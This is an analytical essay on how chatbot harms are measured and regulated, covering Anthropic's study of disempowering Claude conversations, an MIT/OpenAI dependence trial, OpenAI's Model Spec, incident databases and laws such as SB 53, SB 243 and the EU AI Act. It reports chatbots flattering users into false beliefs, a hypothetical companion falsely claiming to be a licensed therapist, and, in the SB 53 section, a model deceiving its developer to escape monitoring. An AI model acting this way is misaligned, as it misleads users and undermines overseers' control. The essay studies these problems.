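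Errors that chatbots share are easier to measure than some other parts of the problem. A regulator could ask the most popular chatbots the same thousand factual questions every few months and publish how often they give the same wrong answer. The results would not show what people believe or whether they checked the answers, but they would give early warning of shared errors without anyone having to prove that they had been harmed.

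## Anthropic's study of lost autonomy in chatbot conversations

Loss of autonomy is harder to check than factual accuracy because nobody has a list of the decisions a person would have made alone. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a chatbot puts people's autonomy at risk. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, when they wrote the paper. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and users rated the worrying conversations higher than average.

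### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly tell her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could nudge her into ranking economic needs above the environment when that ranking does not reflect her values. Or, even if she knows the facts and what she wants, it could draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she submits because she is too busy to check it.

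The definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they are able to do, so losing a skill, such as finding the way without a navigation app, does not meet it by itself. Deference alone does not meet it either, since patients sensibly defer to doctors and some adults choose relationships in which the other person decides.

Transcripts rarely reveal what someone's values are. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of the three distortions. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations where the question hardly arises, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then followed written instructions to rate each of these from "none" to "severe". Other software grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so that no researcher had to read a user's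 messages. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| What the chatbot could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | It confirms the user's belief in a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only its view of right and wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
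| Actions | The user leaves decisions across many parts of life to it | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

False beliefs came mostly from flattery. The chatbot often endorsed what users already suspected, with words like "CONFIRMED", or told them with unwarranted certainty what another person was thinking. It seldom invented facts. For value judgments, it typically called a partner "toxic" or told the user to leave. For actions, it wrote complete scripts, sometimes with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before replying.

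Under the rating instructions, an action's score depends heavily on whether the task is "value-laden", a category that includes ethics, politics, personal relationships and major life decisions. A student who hands in a science paper written by the chatbot is rated "none", while one who hands in an ethics paper written by it is rated "mild". Both students have cheated and missed the practice, but only the second has let software take a moral position for them.

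### From one in 1,300 to 76,000 a day

Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. If 0.076% of them carry a severe risk of false beliefs, that is 76,000 conversations a day. About 48,000 more would carry a severe risk for value judgments, and 17,000 for actions. These figures count conversations, not people, so one very troubled user could account for dozens of them.

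The rate for another chatbot could be quite different. About 40% of the conversations in the sample involved software development, where the risk was close to zero. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least moderate potential for one of the distortions. A companion app, whose users talk almost entirely about these topics, might have a far higher overall rate than Claude.

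Small errors matter here too, as they did in OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis. The researchers compared the ratings with human labels on 50 conversations. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But a test this small could easily miss one false alarm in every 200 conversations that pass the first filter, which would be enough to account for about half of the 76,000. The filter can also make the count too low. In a separate check, it threw out about 12% of the conversations that the full process would have rated moderate or severe for one of the distortions.

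The researchers also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make a distortion more likely. They do not treat these factors as losses of autonomy in themselves.

| Amplifying factor | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user doesn't know who they are without the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
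| Reliance | The user cannot get through a day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user calls it "Master" and asks its permission | 1 in 3,900 |

The more severe a factor was, the more often the conversation also had the potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. This is a correlation, and some of it may arise because the same model rated both. Sharma and colleagues add that autonomy should not always come first. If a user is in danger, a chatbot that patiently helps them clarify their values may delay the assistance they need.

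The risk seems to have grown. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for lost autonomy rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. It also rose within personal topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. But users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Also, as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones.

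### What a transcript leaves out

The severe rates mostly reflect the risk of distortion rather than how often it occurred, so the researchers also searched for signs that a distortion had taken effect. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In 0.018%, or about 270, users seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had drafted. Some wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgments.

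Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a probable lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but regret is an imperfect sign that an action conflicted with someone's values. People also regret angry messages they wrote themselves, and a message that says exactly what someone thinks can still end a relationship. The study also has no baseline, so it can't show whether a user who sent a chatbot's clumsy breakup text would have sent a crueller one unaided.

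The study's software also analysed each conversation without access to the user's other chats. Someone who asks for one message a day, each in a new conversation, would look like a different and much less dependent person each time.

Anthropic's role is harder to assess. Only a developer can search conversations on this scale, and the company published several findings that reflect badly on it, including the upward trend. But its staff led the work on the definitions, and its own model, Opus 4.5, did the rating. About one in eight conversations that week was with the same model, so its replies could contain flattery that it failed to recognise when rating them. The rating instructions also rely a good deal on individual judgment, since the team wrote them partly by having another Claude model question a researcher about where to draw the lines. The team has published the instructions, so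 other companies could apply them to their own chatbots, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on Anthropic's data.

### One user and three theories of autonomy

Suppose Tom asks a chatbot to write every message to his partner, Priya. He pastes in what she wrote, copies the chatbot's reply and sends it to her. He freezes when he has to write about feelings, knows how much he relies on the chatbot, and is glad to have it. Philosophers disagree about what would make Tom's messages his own.

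Harry Frankfurt, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), argued that what matters is people's attitude to their own desires. If one addict hates the craving he gives in to and another embraces his, only the second is moved by a desire he wants to act on. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), similarly understood autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and to accept or change them, provided that manipulation has not distorted the reflection. On this approach, Tom is autonomous if he thinks about the arrangement honestly and still wants it. For Dworkin, his approval would count for less if the chatbot had spent a year telling him how wise he was to consult it.

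Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), thought that people also need an adequate range of options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, who can decide when to eat and sleep but can't decide anything important. The man may endorse every choice he makes, yet he does not control his life. For Raz, it would matter what else Tom could do. At the moment he can phone Priya or send her an awkward message he wrote himself. If he loses the ability to do either, he will have only one option left, even if he likes it.

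Relational theories start from the fact that people develop and exercise autonomy through their dealings with others. Marina Oshana argues that people who live under someone else's control are not autonomous even if they are content. She might ask who controls the chatbot, since its developer could change its personality or double its price overnight. Andrea Westlund asks whether people who defer to others are prepared to answer for doing so when someone challenges them. If Priya asks Tom what he meant by needing more space, he might explain it to her himself or paste her question into the chatbot.

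| | Tom could manage without the chatbot | Tom can no longer write to Priya alone |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | Autonomous | Autonomous, if he accepts being dependent |
| Adequate range of options | Autonomous | Probably not autonomous |
| Relational | Autonomous, if he can answer for his messages | Probably not autonomous |
| The study's rating for actions | Moderate or severe | Severe, if he mentions it |

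The study's definition is closest to Frankfurt's and Dworkin's, because it depends on whether actions fit a person's own values. Sharma and colleagues explicitly depart from Raz by holding that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation. But the rating model cannot detect whether Tom endorses the arrangement, so it rates how much he delegates. One severe example in its instructions is a user who has a chatbot write dating profiles, romantic messages and scripts for vulnerable moments over more than 60 messages. The model would therefore flag Tom even in the first column, where he could count as autonomous under all three theories. That is reasonable for a warning sign, but it would be unfair to treat the flag as a verdict on Tom.

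### Users who asked for it and liked it

Most users in these conversations got what they asked for. They wrote "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and rarely objected to the answer. According to Anthropic, they gave up their own judgment voluntarily rather than being passively manipulated. A count of manipulative cues, like the one Google DeepMind used to measure process harm, might find very few here. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

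A critic can conclude that these people used their autonomy rather than lost it. People have long paid others to write their wedding speeches and asked priests whom they should marry. A researcher who calls such people disempowered replaces their idea of an authentic life with the researcher's own, which is what Sharma and colleagues say a chatbot should not do.

One reply is that users give a thumbs up too early. Ratings fell below average where users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's words against their own values. But the researchers used regret as one of the signs to find those cases, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly, which weakens this evidence. The study does not report how many users sent a message the chatbot had written and were pleased with the result, so it is unclear whether regret is the usual outcome or a rare one. Sharma and colleagues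 do cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to users' wellbeing.

A better reply is that users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. If a chatbot helps convince a man, wrongly, that his colleagues are spying on him, he will be grateful to it. His approval depends on the mistake, much as Bob's approval of conspiracy theories depended on his changed preferences, so it cannot show that the conversation was good for him. He also did not agree to be misled, since he thought he was learning the truth. User satisfaction is therefore almost worthless as evidence when beliefs are distorted, but it is considerably better evidence when users delegate actions, provided that they know what they are handing over and can take it back.

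Priya's position is different because she believes she is getting to know Tom and has agreed to nothing. Tom's satisfaction doesn't affect whether he is deceiving her. The study leaves such effects on other people to future research.

Mill's harm principle would protect Tom's right to continue the arrangement even if it harms him. That is a good argument against forbidding chatbots to write love letters, but it doesn't determine how a chatbot should respond by default, which every developer has to decide. A chatbot could first ask Tom what he wanted Priya to know. This would take him a few seconds, and he could always tell it to skip the question.

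Ordinary training may not teach chatbots to avoid disempowering replies. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, software that predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that a standard Anthropic preference model scored highest made disempowering replies neither much more common nor much rarer.

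### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

An experiment that assigns people to different chatbots can test effects that transcripts only suggest. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use, and emotional dependence, which covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

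People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, and saw less of other people. However, the researchers did not assign people to long or short use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly overall, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

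The differences between randomly assigned groups were smaller and more surprising. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned either voice were less dependent than those assigned text, by roughly a tenth of a point or less on a five-point scale. People assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who could choose their own. Even these comparisons are not fully random, because the voices also led people to talk for longer (about six minutes a day, against just over four for text). Comparing people with equal use therefore means comparing a typical text user with an unusually brief voice user, and the two may differ in other ways.

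Among the heaviest users, non-personal topics were associated with more dependence. This seems to conflict with the Claude study, which found the most risk in personal conversations, but the two studies measured different things. Tom could let a chatbot write all his messages without feeling any affection for it, or adore it and ignore its advice. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who use a chatbot for practical advice may come to depend on it for decisions and lose confidence in their own, but they did not test this in their questionnaires.

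A trial to study autonomy would randomly give some people a chatbot that writes their messages and others one that first asks what they want to say. After several months, researchers could test both groups' ability by asking them to write a message unaided. They could test endorsement separately by showing people their old messages and asking which ones they still stand by. The trial would cost little compared with most medical trials.

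### Human agency as a value in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI addresses the same problem, without counting cases, in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, including minimising harm and human agency. Because these are separate values, a reply that weakens someone's agency falls short of the Spec whether or not it also counts as harmful. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

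The new text comes close to the views of Frankfurt and Dworkin. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI argues that a model also undermines people's agency when it privately decides what they really want. OpenAI had similarly argued in March that training models to obey only the instructions the company considered good for society would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

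Treating agency as a value avoids some of the difficulties of Anthropic's approach. Nobody has to decide whether Tom has been harmed, or how many messages make his case severe. The guidance also applies to every conversation, including the great majority that no classifier would flag. But a value has no threshold, so neither OpenAI nor anyone else can use it to determine when the company has failed. They could not learn from a list of values, for example, that ChatGPT had become twice as likely to run people's relationships for them.

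Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help much with difficult cases, and that the five values often conflict. The angry email is an easy case because almost everyone has regretted sending one. Tom's case is harder because he is calm, has thought about it, and is asking for his two-hundredth message. Faithfulness to his intentions favours writing it, while strengthening his ability to act for himself favours asking him to try a first draft. OpenAI could run Anthropic's published rating instructions on its own conversations to find out how its models usually resolve that conflict.

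## Incident definitions and legal thresholds that make harm countable

Incident databases and reporting laws, unlike OpenAI's commitment to human agency, need a threshold because their designers have to decide in advance which events to count. Some include only harm that an outsider can observe, while others sort cases into dozens of types. Other rules forbid specific conduct, such as posing as a human, and so mostly avoid the need to measure harm.

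### Tangible and intangible harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a framework for recording harm from AI, developed at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University. The framework draws on about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents based mainly on news reports. A case must have four elements: someone or something affected, harm that occurred or could have occurred, a direct link between that harm and a system's behaviour, and a system that counts as AI. In Delhi, a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes. That case does not qualify because the AI did not cause the crash.

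The framework divides harm into two kinds. The last two rows of the table describe the version that CSET uses for its own records.

| | Tangible harm | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Can a third party verify it? | Yes | Usually not, though its effects may be visible |
| Suggested categories | Harm to health or safety, financial loss, damage to property, infrastructure or the environment | Detrimental content, bias, violations of privacy, rights or democratic norms |
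| Who has to be affected | A specific victim whom someone could identify | A group that someone could describe |
| Does CSET separate actual from possible harm? | Yes | No |

Psychological harm can be harder to observe than a tangible harm such as a broken arm. A child who watches a violent video could be harmed without crying. People also disagree about what qualifies as psychological harm. A Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and failed to show the match. Some people would call this a disappointment, and others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

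Hoffmann and Frase argue that data on tangible harm are more consistent than data on intangible harm, and so easier to combine and compare. They therefore keep the two apart, so that disputes about distress don't affect the figures for injuries. Tangible harm is broader than harm in the engineering sense because it includes any financial loss. The $20 charges that 50,000 customers paid because of the savings error would count as tangible harm, and the other 450,000 customers might appear under misinformation, a kind of detrimental content.

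CSET's own version records only three types of intangible harm: detrimental content, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It leaves out psychological harm and privacy. Hoffmann and Frase chose the three because they were common, of interest to policymakers, and relatively easy to assess. The choice is sensible for a small team of annotators, but a policymaker who used the data to set priorities could easily assume that the omitted harms are not a problem.

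### How often coders agree

Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm, but give no rate. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) add that better definitions and examples reduced the disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

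*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children and measured how closely coders agreed on a random sample of 150. For categories of harm, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.8 and tentative ones from 0.67. Coders agreed less about whether to flag a plausible worst case when reports did not confirm that harm had occurred, scoring 0.58 on a similar scale, Cohen's kappa.

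In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders labelled five AI security incidents. The share of all the labels used that the coders had in common averaged 0.71. They disagreed most about harm, an area where two of the three had much less background.

These figures are good enough for spotting common problems but poor for measuring trends. Suppose one annotator finds psychological harm in 100 of 1,000 incidents, and a stricter colleague would find it in 70. If the colleague takes over next year, the database could show a 30% fall even if the amount of harm stays the same.

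Software can make labeling less work and more uniform. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify incidents, and its developers say the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That agreement is useful, but it doesn't show which expert is right when they disagree about a case like the referee's.

Coding rules can also keep a recognised harm from being counted. Jiao and colleagues gave each incident only one code for harm to the individual. They coded the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user as loss of life, so his months of dependence before his death appear only under the cause, as overreliance or misleading human-like design. If he had lived, the dependence could have been recorded as the harm.

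### The OECD's incidents and the EU's serious incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, wrote a definition for governments to share. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, reproduce it. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

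- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not. Safety engineers use the word slightly differently, for the source of possible harm.

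The four headings in the OECD's definition of an AI incident can cover a wide range of harms. They don't mention psychological harm, but the terms "health" and "communities" are broad enough to include it. Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their 1,331 cases from the OECD's incident monitor, and found that harms to dignity, representation and psychological health were among the most common.

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies to report incidents on a similar list, with higher thresholds. A "serious incident" involves a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a company has 2 days to report a disruption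 of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else.

The clause on rights is the one most likely to cover nonphysical harm. Unlike the other clauses, it has no qualifier such as "serious", so a company might have to report every unlawful use of one person's data. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 narrowed the clause. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), companies would have to report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, a limit meant to prevent excessive reporting. If a hiring system rejected one applicant because of her ethnicity, the company would presumably not have to report it, even though her right is as strong as it would be if many others were affected.

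*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm alliance act legal, interprets serious harm to health as including mental as well as physical harm, so mental illness could count. But the reporting duty applies only to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary companion apps. A companion app that drove hundreds of users into depression could therefore fall outside the duty, however serious the harm.

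### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, has a much narrower trigger. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
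3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Even if the savings error had cost 51 million customers $20 each, a total of more than $1 billion, it would not qualify.

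New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues explain that legislators replaced this with California's definition when they amended the law in 2026, so older summaries that give the 100-person figure are out of date.

The fourth trigger requires no injury, which shows that legislators will count deception by itself when they consider it dangerous enough. But it covers only deception of the developer. A model that misleads its developer about its monitoring may have to be reported within 15 days, while one that misleads a million users about their health does not meet this trigger. This limit makes sense in a law about catastrophes, because a model that escapes monitoring could cause one, but it would make much less sense in a general definition of harm.

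### Lists of more than 60 harms

At the other extreme, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* divides harm into nine types and 69 subtypes. One type, autonomy, covers lost or restricted ability to make decisions and control one's identity or output. The volunteers who developed the taxonomy compared it with eight others. All but CSET's included psychological harm, but only three included autonomy.

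*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) lists at least 66 types of harm, including cognitive manipulation, loss of individual agency and the "collapse of epistemic trust". All four of the effects that engineers leave out clearly fit its categories. The taxonomy also covers harms to crops, extraterrestrial life and the reputations of dead people.

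Khan and Prithula tested the list by checking that it covered every harm in a database of more than 1,500 incidents and in 16 works of science fiction. They also rated each broad category under 11 ethical theories and reported a significant consensus that all the categories were unethical. The statistics add little, because they summarise the researchers' own ratings. Even if the list covers every case, it may still be hard to use if two people classify the same case differently.

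The taxonomy's volunteers tested this more directly by making over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and revising definitions where they disagreed. They had not yet tried the taxonomy on anyone outside their group. Annotators could record any number of harms per incident, so a thorough annotator could make the same chatbot look several times as harmful as a hurried annotator would.

Long lists are still useful for finding problems. A developer who reads "over-reliance" on a list may think to test for it. Fearnley and Habli's worry about concept creep applies more strongly when someone adds up the entries or attaches a fine to them.

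### Forbidding conduct instead of measuring harm

One American consumer protection statute uses both approaches. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces its ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone lost money or even believed the claim.

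A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury" that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy, emotional harm is not ordinarily enough, but a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. A regulator applying this policy could therefore add up the $20 charges, but the guidelines on the EU's manipulation ban may not allow this.

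The deception rule already applies to AI. DoNotPay sold a chatbot service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed like a lawyer. In a settlement that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers. The FTC did not have to find a customer who had lost a case because of bad advice. The threshold is low, but the penalties are fairly weak because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act.

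California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies the same idea to companion chatbots. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, its operator must say clearly that it is AI. The operator must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, it must by default remind users it knows are minors that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. A regulator can check whether an operator meets these requirements without assessing any user's mental health.

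But to sue under SB 243, a person must have suffered an "injury in fact". They can then claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user who believed for months that a chatbot was human, and felt fine, would have much the same difficulty showing an injury as the people in *TransUnion* whose files nobody saw.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act similarly requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

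China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health, and told companies not to design services with the goal of making users dependent or replacing human contact. Companies would also have to let users leave easily and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. An inspector could test whether the companion app that reproaches its user at every goodbye breaks the rule about leaving by trying to leave. The ban on emotional manipulation is harder to enforce because it still requires judgments about both influence and harm.

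### A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist

Suppose a character on a free companion app tells adults throughout 2026 that she is a human therapist with a California licence, and the app never corrects the claim. About 40,000 people confide in her, and nobody reports an injury. For the European and Chinese rules, assume the app is also available in Europe and China.

| Rule | Does the case count? | Reason |
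|---|---|---|
| CSET, tangible harm | No | There is no observable injury or loss |
| CSET, intangible harm | Possibly | A coder might label the claim misinformation |
| OECD | Probably as a hazard | Bad advice could plausibly injure someone |
| AI Act, serious incident | No | The app is probably not high-risk, and nobody reported serious harm |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | The character deceived users, not the developer |
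| Taxonomies of 60 or more harms | Yes | Several types fit, including autonomy |
| FTC, deception | Probably | A licence is likely to affect whom people trust with their problems |
| FTC, unfairness | Probably not | There is no evidence of substantial injury |
| SB 243 | Yes | The operator did not disclose that the character was AI |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, from August 2026 | The company did not disclose it to users in the EU |
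| China's 2025 draft | Yes | It also required disclosure |

Most rules based on harm either don't cover the case or treat it as a warning, while most rules based on false statements or missing notices do cover it.

If the company added a line above every conversation saying that all characters are AI, it would probably comply with SB 243, even if the character kept claiming to have a licence. The FTC could still object, because it judges the overall impression, and a small notice may not correct a prominent false claim. California partly closed this gap with AB 489, which since January 2026 has banned AI systems from using words that imply a licensed human is providing health care. Each use of a forbidden phrase is a separate violation, so a state licensing board could count violations by searching the transcripts.

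It is less clear what a database should count. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem because a failure that recurs or spreads across many people could be one incident or thousands. The therapist case could count as 1 incident, 40,000 deceived users or several hundred thousand false sentences. The AI Incident Database's editors have proposed treating near-repeats as "variants" of a known incident, which keeps the list readable but makes the number of entries a poor guide to the number of victims.

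### What narrow and broad rules cost

A narrow rule is practical because a developer can usually tell whether someone has died, and an official who receives only a few reports can investigate each one. But it also encourages companies to focus on preventing the harms they must report. If a safety team can either prevent one reportable injury or stop a chatbot from misleading 40,000 people, a law that counts only the injury gives the team a reason to choose the first, regardless of which does more good.

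Narrow rules also depend on someone noticing the harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A database that relied on complaints would miss most successful deceptions, including the false therapist's.

Broad rules leave companies unsure what they have to do. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that even the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which is far from the broadest, uses many terms that the Act leaves undefined or vague. A cautious company could justify reporting everything, which would make the important cases hard to find, while a less cautious one could justify reporting almost nothing.

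The most serious objection to broad rules is that an official who can punish "misinformation" or "harm to democratic norms" without showing injury has considerable power over what people may say. China's draft combined protections against emotional manipulation with bans on content that endangers national security or spreads rumours that disrupt social order. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, partly because the law did not require the lie to cause harm or benefit the liar. Requiring proof of harm can therefore protect speakers as well as companies.

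This objection is much weaker against a ban on falsely claiming to hold a licence. The claim is specific and easy to check, and the speaker makes it while offering a service to people who may rely on it. Legislators can write such a rule without giving anyone general authority over truth. The objection is weaker still against a duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI, because that duty leaves the chatbot free to argue for anything.

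Mistakes also have different consequences in a database and in law. If a researcher wrongly labels the referee's case as psychological harm, a colleague can correct the entry, whereas the same mistake by a regulator may lead to a large fine for a company. So it is reasonable for a database to record many kinds of harm and note how certain each one is, and for regulators to require more evidence before imposing penalties. The AI Incident Database already hosts one taxonomy whose annotators mark facts as "known" or "potential".

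There is little public evidence yet of how well the new reporting duties work. California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due in 2027, as are the first reports from companion chatbot operators under SB 243. Mills reports that the EU has postponed its main deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, which presumably delays most reports of serious incidents too.

Even with better enforcement, conduct rules would have a further limit. They work against the false therapist because legislators can name what she did wrong. But a student who loses skill by relying on accurate summaries has not been lied to, denied a notice or hindered from leaving. A conduct rule could protect that student only by forbidding something useful, such as summarising a text on request.
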